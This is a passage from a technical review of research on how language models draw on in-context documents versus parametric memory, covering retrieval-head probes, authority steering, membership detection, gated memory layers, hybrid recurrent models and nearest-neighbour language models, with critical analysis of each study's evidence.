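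$W_O^h$ carries the head's output into the residual stream, LN is layer normalization and $U_t$ is the token's part of the unembedding matrix. A linear regression learns a weight $w_h$ for each head, and the weighted sum indicates whether the token came from the passage or from memory. The same weights also locate the source, by finding the position $j$ where the heads' combined attention is strongest:

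$$\hat{j} = \arg\max_j \sum_h w_h\, s_h(t)\, A^h_j$$

In one demonstration, the question is "Where does llama originate from?" The probe classifies "South America" as an answer from memory and "Meta", the company behind the Llama models, as an answer from the text.

The usual measure of such a classifier is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The probe reached 0.95 on Llama, 0.98 on Mistral and 0.94 on Gemma. It also found the right position in the passage 97%, 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. A full backward pass with AttnLRP did better, at 96% to 99%, but it takes extra computation, while the probe uses only quantities from the ordinary run.

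These are the best results in favour of reading the source from an unmodified model, but they relied on counterfactual training passages, which made it possible to label each answer's source from the answer alone. The probe also tests for copying, and many answers that depend on a document do not repeat its words.

### Which heads to watch

Earlier detectors counted a head as a retrieval head if the token it attended to most was also the token the model produced next. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that this test misses heads that use the attended text to promote a different token. In their example, a model must use a phrase about the Eiffel Tower to answer "Yuki". One head gives that phrase 30% of its attention but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another gives it only 8% but adds 1.3 to the logit.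 A detector based on attention would pick the first head, even though the second contributes more to the answer.

Their method, LOCOS, instead scores the contribution that head $h$ draws from each position $j$:

$$\phi^h_j = \alpha^h_j \; U_y \cdot W_O^h v^h_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the value vector and $y$ is the correct token. This is direct logit attribution, divided by source position. A head's final score is its contribution from the passage that holds the answer, minus what it contributes from an average stretch of other text of the same length. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they look.

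Gema and colleagues tested six models on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question shares few words with the relevant passage. They scored outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the reference answer. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads found with the best attention-based detector lowered it to 0.292. The model still recalled facts and did arithmetic almost as well as normal.

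One objection is that these heads were chosen because they raise the answer's logit, so removing them would lower it whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, the researchers disabled other heads that contributed as much to the answer but drew on other parts of the text. Performance stayed near normal. This is a stronger control than disabling random heads, most of which have little effect.

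The evidence for the method's ranking of individual heads is weaker. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore claim only that the selected heads are important as a group. On two other long-document benchmarks, LOCOS heads were the most damaging set to remove in only six of twelve comparisons.

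The active heads also change as the model writes. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the older copying definition separately at every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The set changed quickly. The overlap between consecutive steps (shared heads divided by heads in either set) was 0.28.

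When Lin and colleagues masked the heads that were copying at each step, the model lost far more accuracy than when they masked the same number of heads from a fixed list. They conclude that a fixed list cannot replace the heads active at a given moment. However, they chose the copying heads after a first run had shown which ones pointed at the answer, so a larger effect is to be expected.

A fixed list also covers more of the active heads than they conclude from their overlap figures. The active heads had an overlap of only 0.124 with the 100 heads that copy most often on average, which they take as evidence that even a broad list misses most of the active heads. But 13 heads can have an overlap of at most 0.13 with a list of 100, even if the list contains all of them. On these averages, about 12 of the 13 active heads were on the list. An auditor watching those 100 heads would therefore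 see nearly all the literal copying in this model, but would have to check at each token which of them were active.

These results show that disabling in-context heads is a usable, if imperfect, way to stop a model from drawing on a document. With the document still in place, the model behaves roughly as if it had to answer from memory. Disabling parametric heads is a less effective way to stop recall, because some remains even with 100 heads disabled. Both interventions are subject to the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found, in which later components change their behaviour after an ablation.

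### What makes a model follow the text

Locating the attention heads that read the text does not explain why the model follows it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, September 2026) examined one influence, how authoritatively the text states its claim. A prompt states either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that it is purple according to an unverified rumor, then asks what color the grass is. Qwen2.5-7B followed the text in about 90% of the confident prompts and 14% of the rumor prompts.

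To find where the model represents authority, the researchers used prompts in which the text was true. At each layer, they averaged the running vectors separately for high-authority and low-authority prompts, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding a large multiple of this difference to the rumor prompts at one layer raised the rate of following the text from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it from the confident prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%.

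Steering of this kind proves that the direction can control the choice. It does not prove that the unedited model relies on it, because a large artificial push may have effects that ordinary variation never has. Shih and colleagues therefore ran a second test with values that occur naturally. For two matched prompts, let $z_H$ and $z_L$ be how far the high- and low-authority vectors extend along the unit direction $s$. The test gives the low-authority run the other run's value and leaves everything else in the vector as it was:

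$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

They made the same swap in reverse and repeated it at eight layers. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates of following the text before the swaps, and $p_{H \leftarrow L}$ and $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ are the rates afterwards, the share of the gap that the swaps close is

$$\frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

The result was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, another open model. Random directions scored close to zero. A direction that carried the whole effect would score 200% rather than 100%, because the formula adds the effects of two swaps but divides by only one gap. On average, each swap moved the choice about a third of the way in Qwen and 15% of the way in OLMo. In Llama and OLMo, the effect was only two to three times that of the strongest control direction built from real differences between activations.

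So the unedited model uses the direction that can steer it, but most of the effect of authority does not pass through that direction. Including up to three more directions per layer in the swap raised its average effect in Qwen from 33% to 84% of the gap on new facts. However, directions fitted to shuffled authority labels often worked as well or better, so this increase does not show that the extra directions represent authority.

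The direction also depends on the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from the color questions closed 9% of the gap, while one learned from the materials questions closed 57%. In a test on US states and countries, a direction learned on one set separated high from low authority on the other almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.995, but swapping values along it moved the choice by at most 3.8 percentage points. That test changed only one layer at a time, so it is not directly comparable with the eight-layer swaps. Still, it shows that a probe can detect a property in the model's vectors almost without error even when changing that property there hardly affects the answer.

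### Comparing runs with and without the document

The studies described so far tested models mainly on documents that contradict the model's memory or contain information planted for the test. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which the document and the model's memory agree, and the output looks the same whichever source produced it. Its method, Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), is named after the psychology of how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

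CRM runs the model twice, once with a document in the prompt and once without, and records the running vector at the last token in each run. Call these $h^c_\ell$ and $h^0_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. The difference between them is how far the document moved the model's internal state. To reduce it to one number per layer, CRM projects the difference onto a direction $v_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LTS}_\ell = \langle h^c_\ell - h^0_\ell,\; v_\ell \rangle$$

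LTS stands for latent trajectory shift. The direction $v_\ell$ is the one along which these differences vary most across 100 sample documents. Finding it requires no information about which documents the model has seen. A logistic regression then combines the numbers from roughly 10 to 23 layers with a few measures of how the output changes, though these measures contribute almost nothing.

The classifier predicts membership, meaning whether a document was in the model's training data. Yu and colleagues reason that a model can recall a document only if it has seen it, so distinguishing seen from unseen documents is a first step towards detecting recall. They tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 250 passages each from WikiMIA, a benchmark of short Wikipedia excerpts. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.836, so the average classifier would rank a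 seen passage above an unseen one about five times in six. The best of three baselines that use the probability the model assigns to the text averaged only 0.572.

Those baselines see much less than CRM does, since they use the document's probability and none of the model's internal vectors. The comparison is closer against methods with similar access:

| Information given to the classifier | Mean AUC over nine models |
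|---|---|
| Probability of the document's text (best of three measures) | 0.572 |
| Final-layer vector for the document alone | 0.762 |
| Size of the difference between the two runs at each layer | 0.812 |
| CRM | 0.836 |

Most of the advantage therefore comes from looking inside the model. For both Llama models, the document's own vector did better than CRM and needed no second run. The projection has one clear benefit over the size of the difference alone. When the experimenters paired seen passages with unseen ones on similar topics, the size measure fell from 0.929 to 0.580 on Mistral, while CRM stayed at about 0.84.

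Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. The 100 documents used to set the direction are also among the 250 used for evaluation. This overlap is a greater concern for a variant that learns its direction from labelled documents, with reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98, than for the standard version, which uses no labels at that stage. The scores also vary between experiments. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.778 in the main comparison and 0.957 in a later one on the same benchmark.

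### Does the method detect memory or dates?

WikiMIA's seen and unseen passages also differ in age. Yu and colleagues report that the seen passages come from Wikipedia text dated before March 20, 2017, and the unseen ones from after February 1, 2018. Later text mentions later events, people and products, and a model's internal state could reflect those differences even if training exposure had no effect. The topic control replaces each unseen passage with one on a closer topic, but it does not remove this problem because every replacement still comes from the later period.

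The labels are also doubtful. All nine models came out in 2024, when several years of Wikipedia text from after February 2018 were available for training, so some of the supposedly unseen passages may have been in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that the labels indicate likely exposure, not verified inclusion. If a model had seen both groups of passages, a classifier that separated them would have to be using something other than membership in the training data.

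On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method performed at about the level of guessing, with AUC between 0.485 and 0.552 across three models and two tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's design. By their account, it takes seen and unseen documents from different collections, so membership is mixed up with the type of text. They conclude that CRM works only when the two groups come from similar sources.

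This explanation is hard to accept. If the groups contained different types of text, a classifier should find them easier to separate, because it could use the type as a clue. Results on a third benchmark, BookMIA, add to the difficulty. It compares excerpts from books inside and outside a known training collection, and CRM scored 0.84 to 0.97 on it. The researchers attribute this strong signal to the clear boundary between the two groups of books, yet they blame a boundary between collections for the failure on MIMIR. A simpler possibility is that CRM detects a difference in dates on WikiMIA and that MIMIR has no comparable difference. MIMIR's labels may also be a poor guide to what these models saw, since the models' developers have not published full lists of training documents. Testing seen and unseen passages from the same months, on a model with public training data, could separate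 these explanations.

Yu and colleagues also added random noise to groups of layers to see which ones the signal depended on. Noise in an early group of Qwen's layers lowered the classifier's AUC by about 0.4, while noise in Llama's late layers lowered it by only 0.02. This helps locate the signal, but because the experiment measured the classifier's performance, it does not establish that the model used the same signal to produce its answer.

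Even a perfect membership detector would not show whether a model answered from the passage or from memory. A model may read a passage closely even if it saw that passage in training. It may also answer from memory when the passage is new, because it learned the same fact from other documents. For example, a page written yesterday can state that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The researchers state that CRM does not certify the source of any single answer, and that finding no difference between the two groups does not show that a model is safe.

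This limits what the prototype audit server can be used for. The server displays the shift at each layer while a model is running, with an average delay of 238 milliseconds, but nobody has yet tested it in production. An operator could use it to flag documents that the model processes in an unusual way, but a high score does not prove that the model ignored the document.

### Why agreement is harder than conflict

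When a document contradicts the model's memory, the answer shows which source the model used. Researchers can use this answer as a label for training a probe or as the outcome when testing an intervention. They can establish which heads carry the document's answer, how the wording of a claim changes its influence, and whether removing a component reverses the result. For example, when Kahardipraja and colleagues removed in-context heads, the original, true answers came back. A company worried about false documents overriding correct knowledge can use such results directly.

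When the document and the model's parametric memory agree, the answer doesn't show which source the model used, so it can't be used to label the source. In the Berlin case, retrieval heads may copy the word from the document while parametric heads add to the same logit. A probe might then classify the answer as coming from the document. It could be correct that copying took place, even though the model would have answered "Berlin" without any document. Disabling the retrieval heads would probably leave the answer unchanged, because either source is enough to produce it.

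If "Berlin" were changed to "Bonn" in the document, the model's answer would again indicate which source it used, but the document would then conflict with the model's stored knowledge. The heads may work differently when the two conflict. In the banana example of Kamath and colleagues, agreement between the text and stored knowledge affected where some heads attended. True passages could therefore produce different activity from the false passages a probe was trained on, and the probe's AUC on false passages would not measure how often it is wrong on true ones.

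Yu and colleagues propose experiments that force a model to use one source, so that researchers know the correct label even when both sources give the same answer. Researchers can easily force the model to use memory by removing the document. Forcing it to use the document would require the context-alone run, which an ordinary transformer does not support.

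## Gates between recent context and retrieved memory inside attention

A designer who wants to run a model with one source at a time can give that source a separate path and a way to control it. *Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) added such a path for text that the model had already processed but could no longer attend to. It was designed to handle long documents, not to make models auditable. The model stored the keys and values that one layer had computed for earlier text, and that layer could search them. Each head in the layer had a gate, a learned number that set the proportions in which it mixed results from this external memory with results from the recent text.

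The gate separates recent text from older text, while parametric memory stays in the weights that process both. It can therefore help establish whether a name came from the current page or from chapter one, but not whether "Berlin" came from a document or from training.

### One token through the memory layer

Suppose a novel names a ship the *Marigold* in chapter one, and 20,000 tokens later continues "They rowed back to the". The standard model in the experiments has 12 layers, and only layer 9 can read the memory. In layers 1 to 8, the running vector at "the" gathers information from roughly the previous 512 tokens through ordinary attention.

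At layer 9, each of the eight heads computes one query from that vector and uses it twice. It attends to the recent text, which gives a vector $V_c$. It also searches the memory for the 32 stored keys that best match the query, applies a separate softmax to them and averages their values, which gives $V_m$. If one of the 32 entries comes from "Marigold" in chapter one, $V_m$ can carry the name. The head then combines the two results:

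$$g = \sigma(b), \qquad V_a = g\,V_m + (1-g)\,V_c$$

Here $b$ is the head's learned number and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A $b$ of 1.39 gives a gate of 0.8. The head's output matrix writes $V_a$ into the residual stream, which then passes through the layer's FFN and three more layers before the model scores "Marigold". Afterwards, the model adds the new keys and values from layer 9 to the memory. It empties the memory when a new document begins.

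On long web articles, adding 8,192 tokens of memory lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from 17.20 to 14.42. A larger memory helped most with rare words, such as proper names and function names. In a collection of formal proofs, Wu and colleagues checked ten cases in which the model had to predict the name of a lemma, and in eight it had retrieved the body of that lemma. An auditor could repeat this check because the memory keeps separate entries and each lookup returns specific positions. However, their check used an older version of the model without the gate, so it can't show how gate values relate to what the memory supplied.

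### Why a gate of 0.8 is not an 80% share

Since the head adds its two results, its output splits exactly into a memory term and a recent-context term. Leaving out normalization, their direct contributions to the logit of a token $t$ are

$$g\,(V_m W_O)\cdot U_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-g)\,(V_c W_O)\cdot U_t$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix and $U_t$ is the token's part of the unembedding matrix. The gate is only one factor in each product. The size and direction of the two vectors matter as well.

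For a small example, suppose the ship's name also appears on the current page. Let each vector have two numbers, of which the first is the push towards "Marigold" and the second affects only other tokens. With a gate of 0.8, $V_m = (0.5,\ 2)$ and $V_c = (6,\ 1)$, the calculation is:

| | Memory | Recent context | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Vector after the gate | (0.4, 1.6) | (1.2, 0.2) | |
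| Length of that vector | 1.65 | 1.22 | 58% |
| Push towards "Marigold" | 0.4 | 1.2 | 25% |

Memory has 80% of the weight but contributes a quarter of the increase in the logit of "Marigold". If the first number in $V_m$ were −0.5, memory would lower that logit by 0.4, and its share could not be expressed as a percentage between 0 and 100.

Even the 25% covers only the direct effect of one head. Every position in the recent text also reads from the memory at layer 9. If the head retrieved the name at the word "ship" two sentences earlier, an ordinary head in layer 10 can carry the name to the last position without the name passing through any gate, so older text leaks into what looks like recent context. The recent text also affects the memory's term, because it determines the query and therefore which entries the head retrieves. The stored values, like any others computed above the first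 layer, can contain knowledge from the weights.

Placing the memory in the last layer would remove most of the later mixing. Wu and colleagues tried this on mathematics papers, for performance reasons. Perplexity was 2.43 with the memory in layer 12, the last layer, and 2.37 with it in layer 9, compared with 2.67 for a similar model without memory. Moving the memory to the last layer therefore kept about four-fifths of the gain seen with layer 9, a fairly small loss for an auditor who wants a cleaner split.

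The gate in these experiments also has the same value for every token. When Wu and colleagues compared a larger memory with a smaller one on a single paper, a few tokens accounted for most of the improvement and some predictions became worse. Because the retrieved entries have their own softmax, their weights sum to one even when none is relevant, so a head with a gate of 0.8 still mixes in their weighted average. A gate that depends on the token, as in some designs that look up stored memory by token, would solve this problem but not the others.

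Wu and colleagues observed that most heads in layer 9, the only layer with access to external memory, came to attend almost exclusively to that memory during training. The model still used recent text through its other eleven layers, which may be why the heads in layer 9 were most useful for distant text.

Gates near 1 also complicate ablation. If an auditor empties the memory, a head with a gate of 0.99 passes on only 1% of what it computed from the recent text. If the auditor instead sets the gate to 0, the head passes on all of it, which it rarely did in training. Both tests remove the memory, but they could produce different results about what the model can do without it.

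### Later versions of the gate

Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal (2024), in *Leave No Context Behind*, kept one gate per head but gave every layer a memory. Their method, Infini-attention, replaces the growing list of keys and values with one matrix of fixed size for each head. After each segment of 2,048 tokens, the head adds the new keys $K$ and values $V$ to its matrix $M$, and it reads from the matrix with its queries $Q$:

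$$M_s = M_{s-1} + \phi(K)^{\top}V, \qquad A_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\phi(Q)\,M_{s-1}}{\phi(Q)\,z_{s-1}}$$

The function $\phi$ makes the numbers positive, and $z$ is a running sum of the transformed keys that keeps the result on a stable scale. This memory was 114 times smaller than the one in a Memorizing Transformer, and the model still predicted books better, with a perplexity of 9.65 against 11.37. But the matrix adds all the entries together, so listing the passages behind an answer, as Wu and colleagues did, would require also keeping the original keys and values.

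Munkhdalai and colleagues found that after training, some heads were specialized, with gates near 0 or 1, while others were mixers, with gates near 0.5. Every layer had at least one head that relied mainly on recent text. A gate very close to 0 is more informative than one in the middle because it nearly removes the head's own memory retrieval from its output, unless the memory vector is very large. Older text may still affect that output, though, because every layer uses the memory and the recent positions the head attends to may already hold information that lower layers retrieved.

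*Titans* (2025) uses a small neural network as the memory and keeps changing its weights while the model reads. For each token, the memory network tries to produce the token's value from its key, and a larger error generally causes a larger update. The paper proposes three ways to connect this network to attention. In the gated form, attention over a sliding window of recent tokens gives $y$, the memory gives $\mathcal{M}(x)$, and the output is

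$$o = y \otimes \mathcal{M}(x)$$

where $\otimes$ can be any nonlinear gate. In the experiments, the model normalized both outputs with learned weights and then applied a nonlinear function. *Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts the design to reinforcement learning, describes the gate as an element-wise product. On that reading, there is no mixing proportion to report. If attention supplies 3 and memory supplies 2, the output is 6, and setting either to zero gives zero. This is the 0, 0, 0, 1 pattern of the multiple-choice example.

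*Titans* reports performance but not gate values. With 760 million parameters, the gated version averaged 52.5% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model from its description because there was no public code. They mainly tested the version that feeds the memory's output into attention, and found that the memory improved results over attention alone. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory keep learning from new articles, performance barely changed. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from what the memory stores at run time and how much from having an extra trained component.

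### Attention and a recurrent state

Many current models are hybrids that interleave attention layers with recurrent layers, giving them two routes for past text with no gate between them. Attention layers can return to individual earlier tokens, while recurrent layers have only a compressed state of fixed size, which they update at each token much as Infini-attention updates its matrix. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent ones. All of them write to the same residual stream, so researchers can't directly read off how much each route contributes.

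To measure the use of each route, Lee, Singh and colleagues, in *Balancing Memory Pathways* (October 2026), first ablated all the layers of one type and recorded the rise in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the correct text a lower probability. On questions that required finding a fact in a text, ablating attention raised it by 5.3 and ablating the recurrent layers raised it by 1.5. On books, the increases were 1.3 for attention and 3.7 for the recurrent layers.

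The two ablations remove very different numbers of layers, but this difference alone can't explain why the order reverses. Lee and colleagues conclude that attention matters more for precise recall, and that recurrence matters more for combining information across a text. The books result is weaker evidence for the claim about recurrence. Recurrent layers make up three-quarters of the model and also process nearby words, so ablating them damages much more than the model's memory of earlier pages.

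A second test, closer to what an auditor needs, leaves every layer running and only blocks information from passing from the document to the question. In the attention-only condition, the recurrent state resets at the boundary between the document and the question. In the recurrent-only condition, a mask prevents the question's tokens from attending to the document. Average accuracy across six question-answering datasets was 30.2% with both routes open, 20.2% with attention only and 5.1% with the recurrent state only.

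These results cover three of the four conditions in a table that treats the two routes as the sources. Closing the recurrent route lowers the score by 10.0 percentage points when attention is available, but the model scores only 5.1% with the recurrent route alone. The recurrent state therefore contributes more alongside attention than by itself. The missing condition is the run with both routes closed, in which the model would answer from the question and its parametric memory. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the 5.1%, if any, came from the document.

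The labels also describe only which mechanism carried information across the boundary. Both types of layer work normally within the document, so the keys and values that attention later uses already contain information from the recurrent layers. The attention-only score of 20.2% therefore does not measure how well attention works without recurrence.

Attention alone preserved 63% of the model's accuracy on verbatim questions, whose answers appear word for word in the document, and 46% on other questions. It preserved 60% when one piece of evidence was enough and 50% when the answer required several. Attention seems to matter most when the model can copy the answer. Every question is either verbatim or not, so the overall rate should lie between 46% and 63%, but it is 67% (20.2 out of 30.2). A difference in averaging may explain this, and the gap between the groups is probably more reliable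 than either percentage.

### How a short window changes the use of memory

In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) studied how such a balance arises in training. Their hybrid models alternated recurrent layers with sliding-window attention layers. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter versions with windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens, then tested whether each could find a planted fact in a long text.

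The model with a 128-token window scored 16 percentage points higher on average than the one with a 2,048-token window, even though a longer window gives the model direct access to more text. On the simplest version of the task, with texts of 131,000 tokens, models with shorter windows still found the fact about 30% of the time, while the model with the longest window almost never did.

Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to how much earlier text attention could reach during training. With a window of 2,048 tokens, attention could reach most of the useful text, so the recurrent layers got little training in carrying facts over long distances. With a window of 128, many facts could reach the current token only through the recurrent state. To check this explanation, they trained a model with only window attention. With the 2,048-token window, it performed much like the hybrid, which suggests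 that the hybrid's recurrent layers added little to recall.

In a further experiment, the window switched at random between short and long during most of training. At 7 billion parameters, a model trained this way averaged 37.9% on the planted-fact tasks, against 29.5% for one trained only with the long window. This comparison is particularly clean because both models used the same architecture and the same 2,048-token window when tested.

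The advantage of short windows is less clear on more realistic tasks. On LongBench, which includes summarization and questions about documents, the model trained with a fixed window of 128 tokens scored slightly lower than the one with a fixed window of 2,048. When Cabannes and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers with the type that Qwen3.5 uses, the short window again scored higher at finding planted facts, 40.6% to 28.8%. The long window did best on LongBench and on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts. The experiments are good evidence that training affects how much a model uses its recurrent state for recall, but they don't show that using it more always makes a model better.

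### The same architecture with a different division of work

Lee and colleagues shifted the balance in Qwen3.5 without changing its architecture. Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised overall accuracy but left the recurrent route almost as weak as before. They then added an auxiliary loss that required the model to answer while the mask blocked attention to the document.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrent state only |
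|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the auxiliary loss | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, closing the attention route lowered the score by 29.6 points, and closing the recurrent route lowered it by 9.6. With the auxiliary loss, the drops were 15.7 and 14.8 points. The two single-route scores added up to less than the score with both routes open after ordinary fine-tuning, but with the auxiliary loss they added up to 46.5%, compared with 38.5% with both open. The routes therefore partly duplicated each other after training with the auxiliary loss, unless the model could answer more than 8% of questions with both routes closed.

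Some of this change may have occurred because the auxiliary loss trained the model under the mask that defines the recurrent-only condition. The earlier versions were first run with that mask during evaluation. Their 5% may therefore understate how much information the recurrent state held, because later layers had not learned to answer from it with attention blocked. Lee and colleagues also tried the opposite auxiliary loss, which blocked the recurrent route during training. It still raised recurrent-only accuracy to 11.3%, which suggests that training with any boundary blocked helps.

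A model can also have a route that contributes nothing useful. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave an attention-based model, Qwen3-4B, two memories of each document: a written summary and a set of stored keys and values. After ordinary fine-tuning, replacing the stored keys and values with ones from an unrelated document raised accuracy by 2.4 points, while replacing the summary lowered it by 11.4. The swap test showed that the stored keys and values were slightly harmful, which a diagram of the model would not reveal.

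An architectural split therefore determines where an auditor can intervene, but the auditor must measure how much each route carries for a given set of weights and kind of question. A company that fine-tunes its model needs to repeat the measurement, even if the architecture and gates stay the same. Gate values can help the auditor choose which heads to test, but the auditor still has to run the tests.

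## Combining memory and model only at the output

A gate inside an attention layer can't keep two sources separate for long, because later layers process the combined result. Designers can avoid this by combining the memory's and the model's complete predictions after the last layer. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Generalization through Memorization* with the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), which adds an external memory to a trained transformer without changing its weights.

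### From datastore to prediction

Khandelwal and colleagues first run the trained model over a collection of text and store a key and a value for each token. The value is the token $w_i$ itself, and the key is the vector $f(c_i)$ that the model computes from the preceding text $c_i$, taken just before the FFN in the last layer. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the resulting datastore has 103 million entries.

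To predict the next token of a new text $x$, the model computes the same kind of vector, $f(x)$, and uses it as a query. A search finds the 1,024 stored keys closest to it. These neighbours, $\mathcal{N}$, vote for the tokens that followed them, and closer neighbours count for more:

$$p_{\text{memory}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{(k,v)\in\mathcal{N},\,v=y} e^{-d(k,\,f(x))}}{\sum_{(k,v)\in\mathcal{N}} e^{-d(k,\,f(x))}}$$

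Here $d$ is the squared distance between two vectors. A token that followed none of the neighbours gets a probability of zero. The transformer also finishes its ordinary prediction, and the system mixes the two with a fixed weight $\lambda$:

$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{memory}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}$$

In one test article, about a New Zealand rugby team that toured in 1888–89, the words "having made a significant impact on the" are followed by "development". The transformer gave that word a probability of 12.4%. The datastore held a passage about the same team's captain in which "development" follows "had a lasting impact on the", and this entry received 99.8% of the neighbours' total weight. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the best setting on WikiText-103, the final probability is 34%.

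The datastore lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it contained only text that the model had already trained on. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a datastore of about 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. The method requires a search for every token and a lot of storage. The datastore in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) had nearly 150 million entries and needed about 300 GB.

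### The share of a probability owed to memory

The final probability is a sum of two terms, neither of which can be negative. Dividing the memory's term by the total therefore gives its share:

$$s = \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}}{\lambda\,p_{\text{memory}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose $\lambda$, the memory's weight, is 0.25, and the memory gives a token a probability of 0.8 while the model gives it 0.1. The memory's share of the token's combined probability is $0.2/0.275$, or about 73%, although the memory has only a quarter of the weight.

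Suppose a system picked a source at random, choosing the memory a quarter of the time, and then drew a token from that source's predictions. It would produce every token as often as kNN-LM does. The 73% is how often this token would have come from the memory when the system produced it. The gates inside attention have no such interpretation, because the vectors they mix can raise or lower a logit.

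An auditor can divide the memory's share further among the stored entries. In one example, an article about a singer mentions her role in "Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The memory assigned "Carmen" a probability of 0.624, and the model assigned it 0.167. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the memory contributes 55% of the final probability, and a single stored passage, about operas that Mahler brought to a theatre, contributes 32%.

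The share is different from the effect of removing the memory. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 restores the original model's prediction, and no later layer can compensate for the change. The probability then falls by

$$p - p_{\text{model}} = \lambda\,(p_{\text{memory}} - p_{\text{model}})$$

| Case, with $\lambda = 0.25$ | Memory | Model | Combined | Memory's share | After removing the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
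| Worked example | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 73% | 0.1 |
| "Carmen" | 0.624 | 0.167 | 0.281 | 55% | 0.167 |
| Model more confident than memory | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 18% | 0.6 |

In the first case, removing the memory lowers the token's probability by 64%, less than the memory's 73% share, because the model's weight rises from 0.75 to 1. In the last case, the memory has an 18% share but makes the token less likely. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) notes that mixing raises a token's probability only when the memory gives it a higher probability than the model does. An auditor would need to report both the memory's share and the effect of removing it.

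### What the split leaves mixed

The remaining 27% in the worked example comes from an ordinary transformer, so it still combines context and parametric memory. If a RAG system had placed a document in the prompt, the document's direct influence on the prediction would also be in that 27%.

The memory's term also depends on the other sources. Nearly the whole network helps produce the query, so the query depends on the words in the context and on how the weights process them. Rewording a question can retrieve different neighbours. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 therefore doesn't isolate the memory, because the transformer still produces the query that selects the neighbours. The memory alone is also a poor language model, with Xu and colleagues reporting infinite perplexity because it sometimes gives the correct token a probability of zero.

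When the datastore holds the model's own training text, deleting a passage from it does not remove what the model learned from that passage. A better score with the datastore also does not prove that the datastore supplied missing facts. Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a second trained output matrix that had only one vector per vocabulary token and took as input the same kind of vector that kNN uses as its query. Mixing this matrix's predictions with the model's recovered about 55% of the datastore's improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining two predictions made from different internal vectors, which does not require stored passages.

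The memory's influence also leaks from one token to the next. Once the system has written "Carmen" with the memory's help, the transformer processes that word like any other part of the context. The share is therefore exact only for a single token, given the text so far. To find out how the datastore affected a whole answer, an auditor has to generate the answer again with $\lambda$ at 0.

### Caches and pointers

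kNN-LM extends an older method, the neural cache of Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*. The cache stores the model's recent internal vectors with the words that followed them, and mixes its prediction with the model's in the same way. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, extended the store to millions of past states by using approximate search.

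The 2016 experiments also showed a weakness of using a fixed $\lambda$. On the development set of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, the missing word had usually appeared earlier in the passage, and the cache lowered perplexity from 4,088 to 138. On a control set, where the missing word had appeared earlier only 14% of the time, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. Grave and colleagues suggested letting $\lambda$ depend on the current text.

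Pointer-generator networks have such a weight. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, designed them to summarize news articles with a recurrent network that can either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. At each step, the network computes a probability of generating, $p_{\text{gen}}$, from its current state:

$$P(w) = (1-p_{\text{gen}})\,P_{\text{copy}}(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

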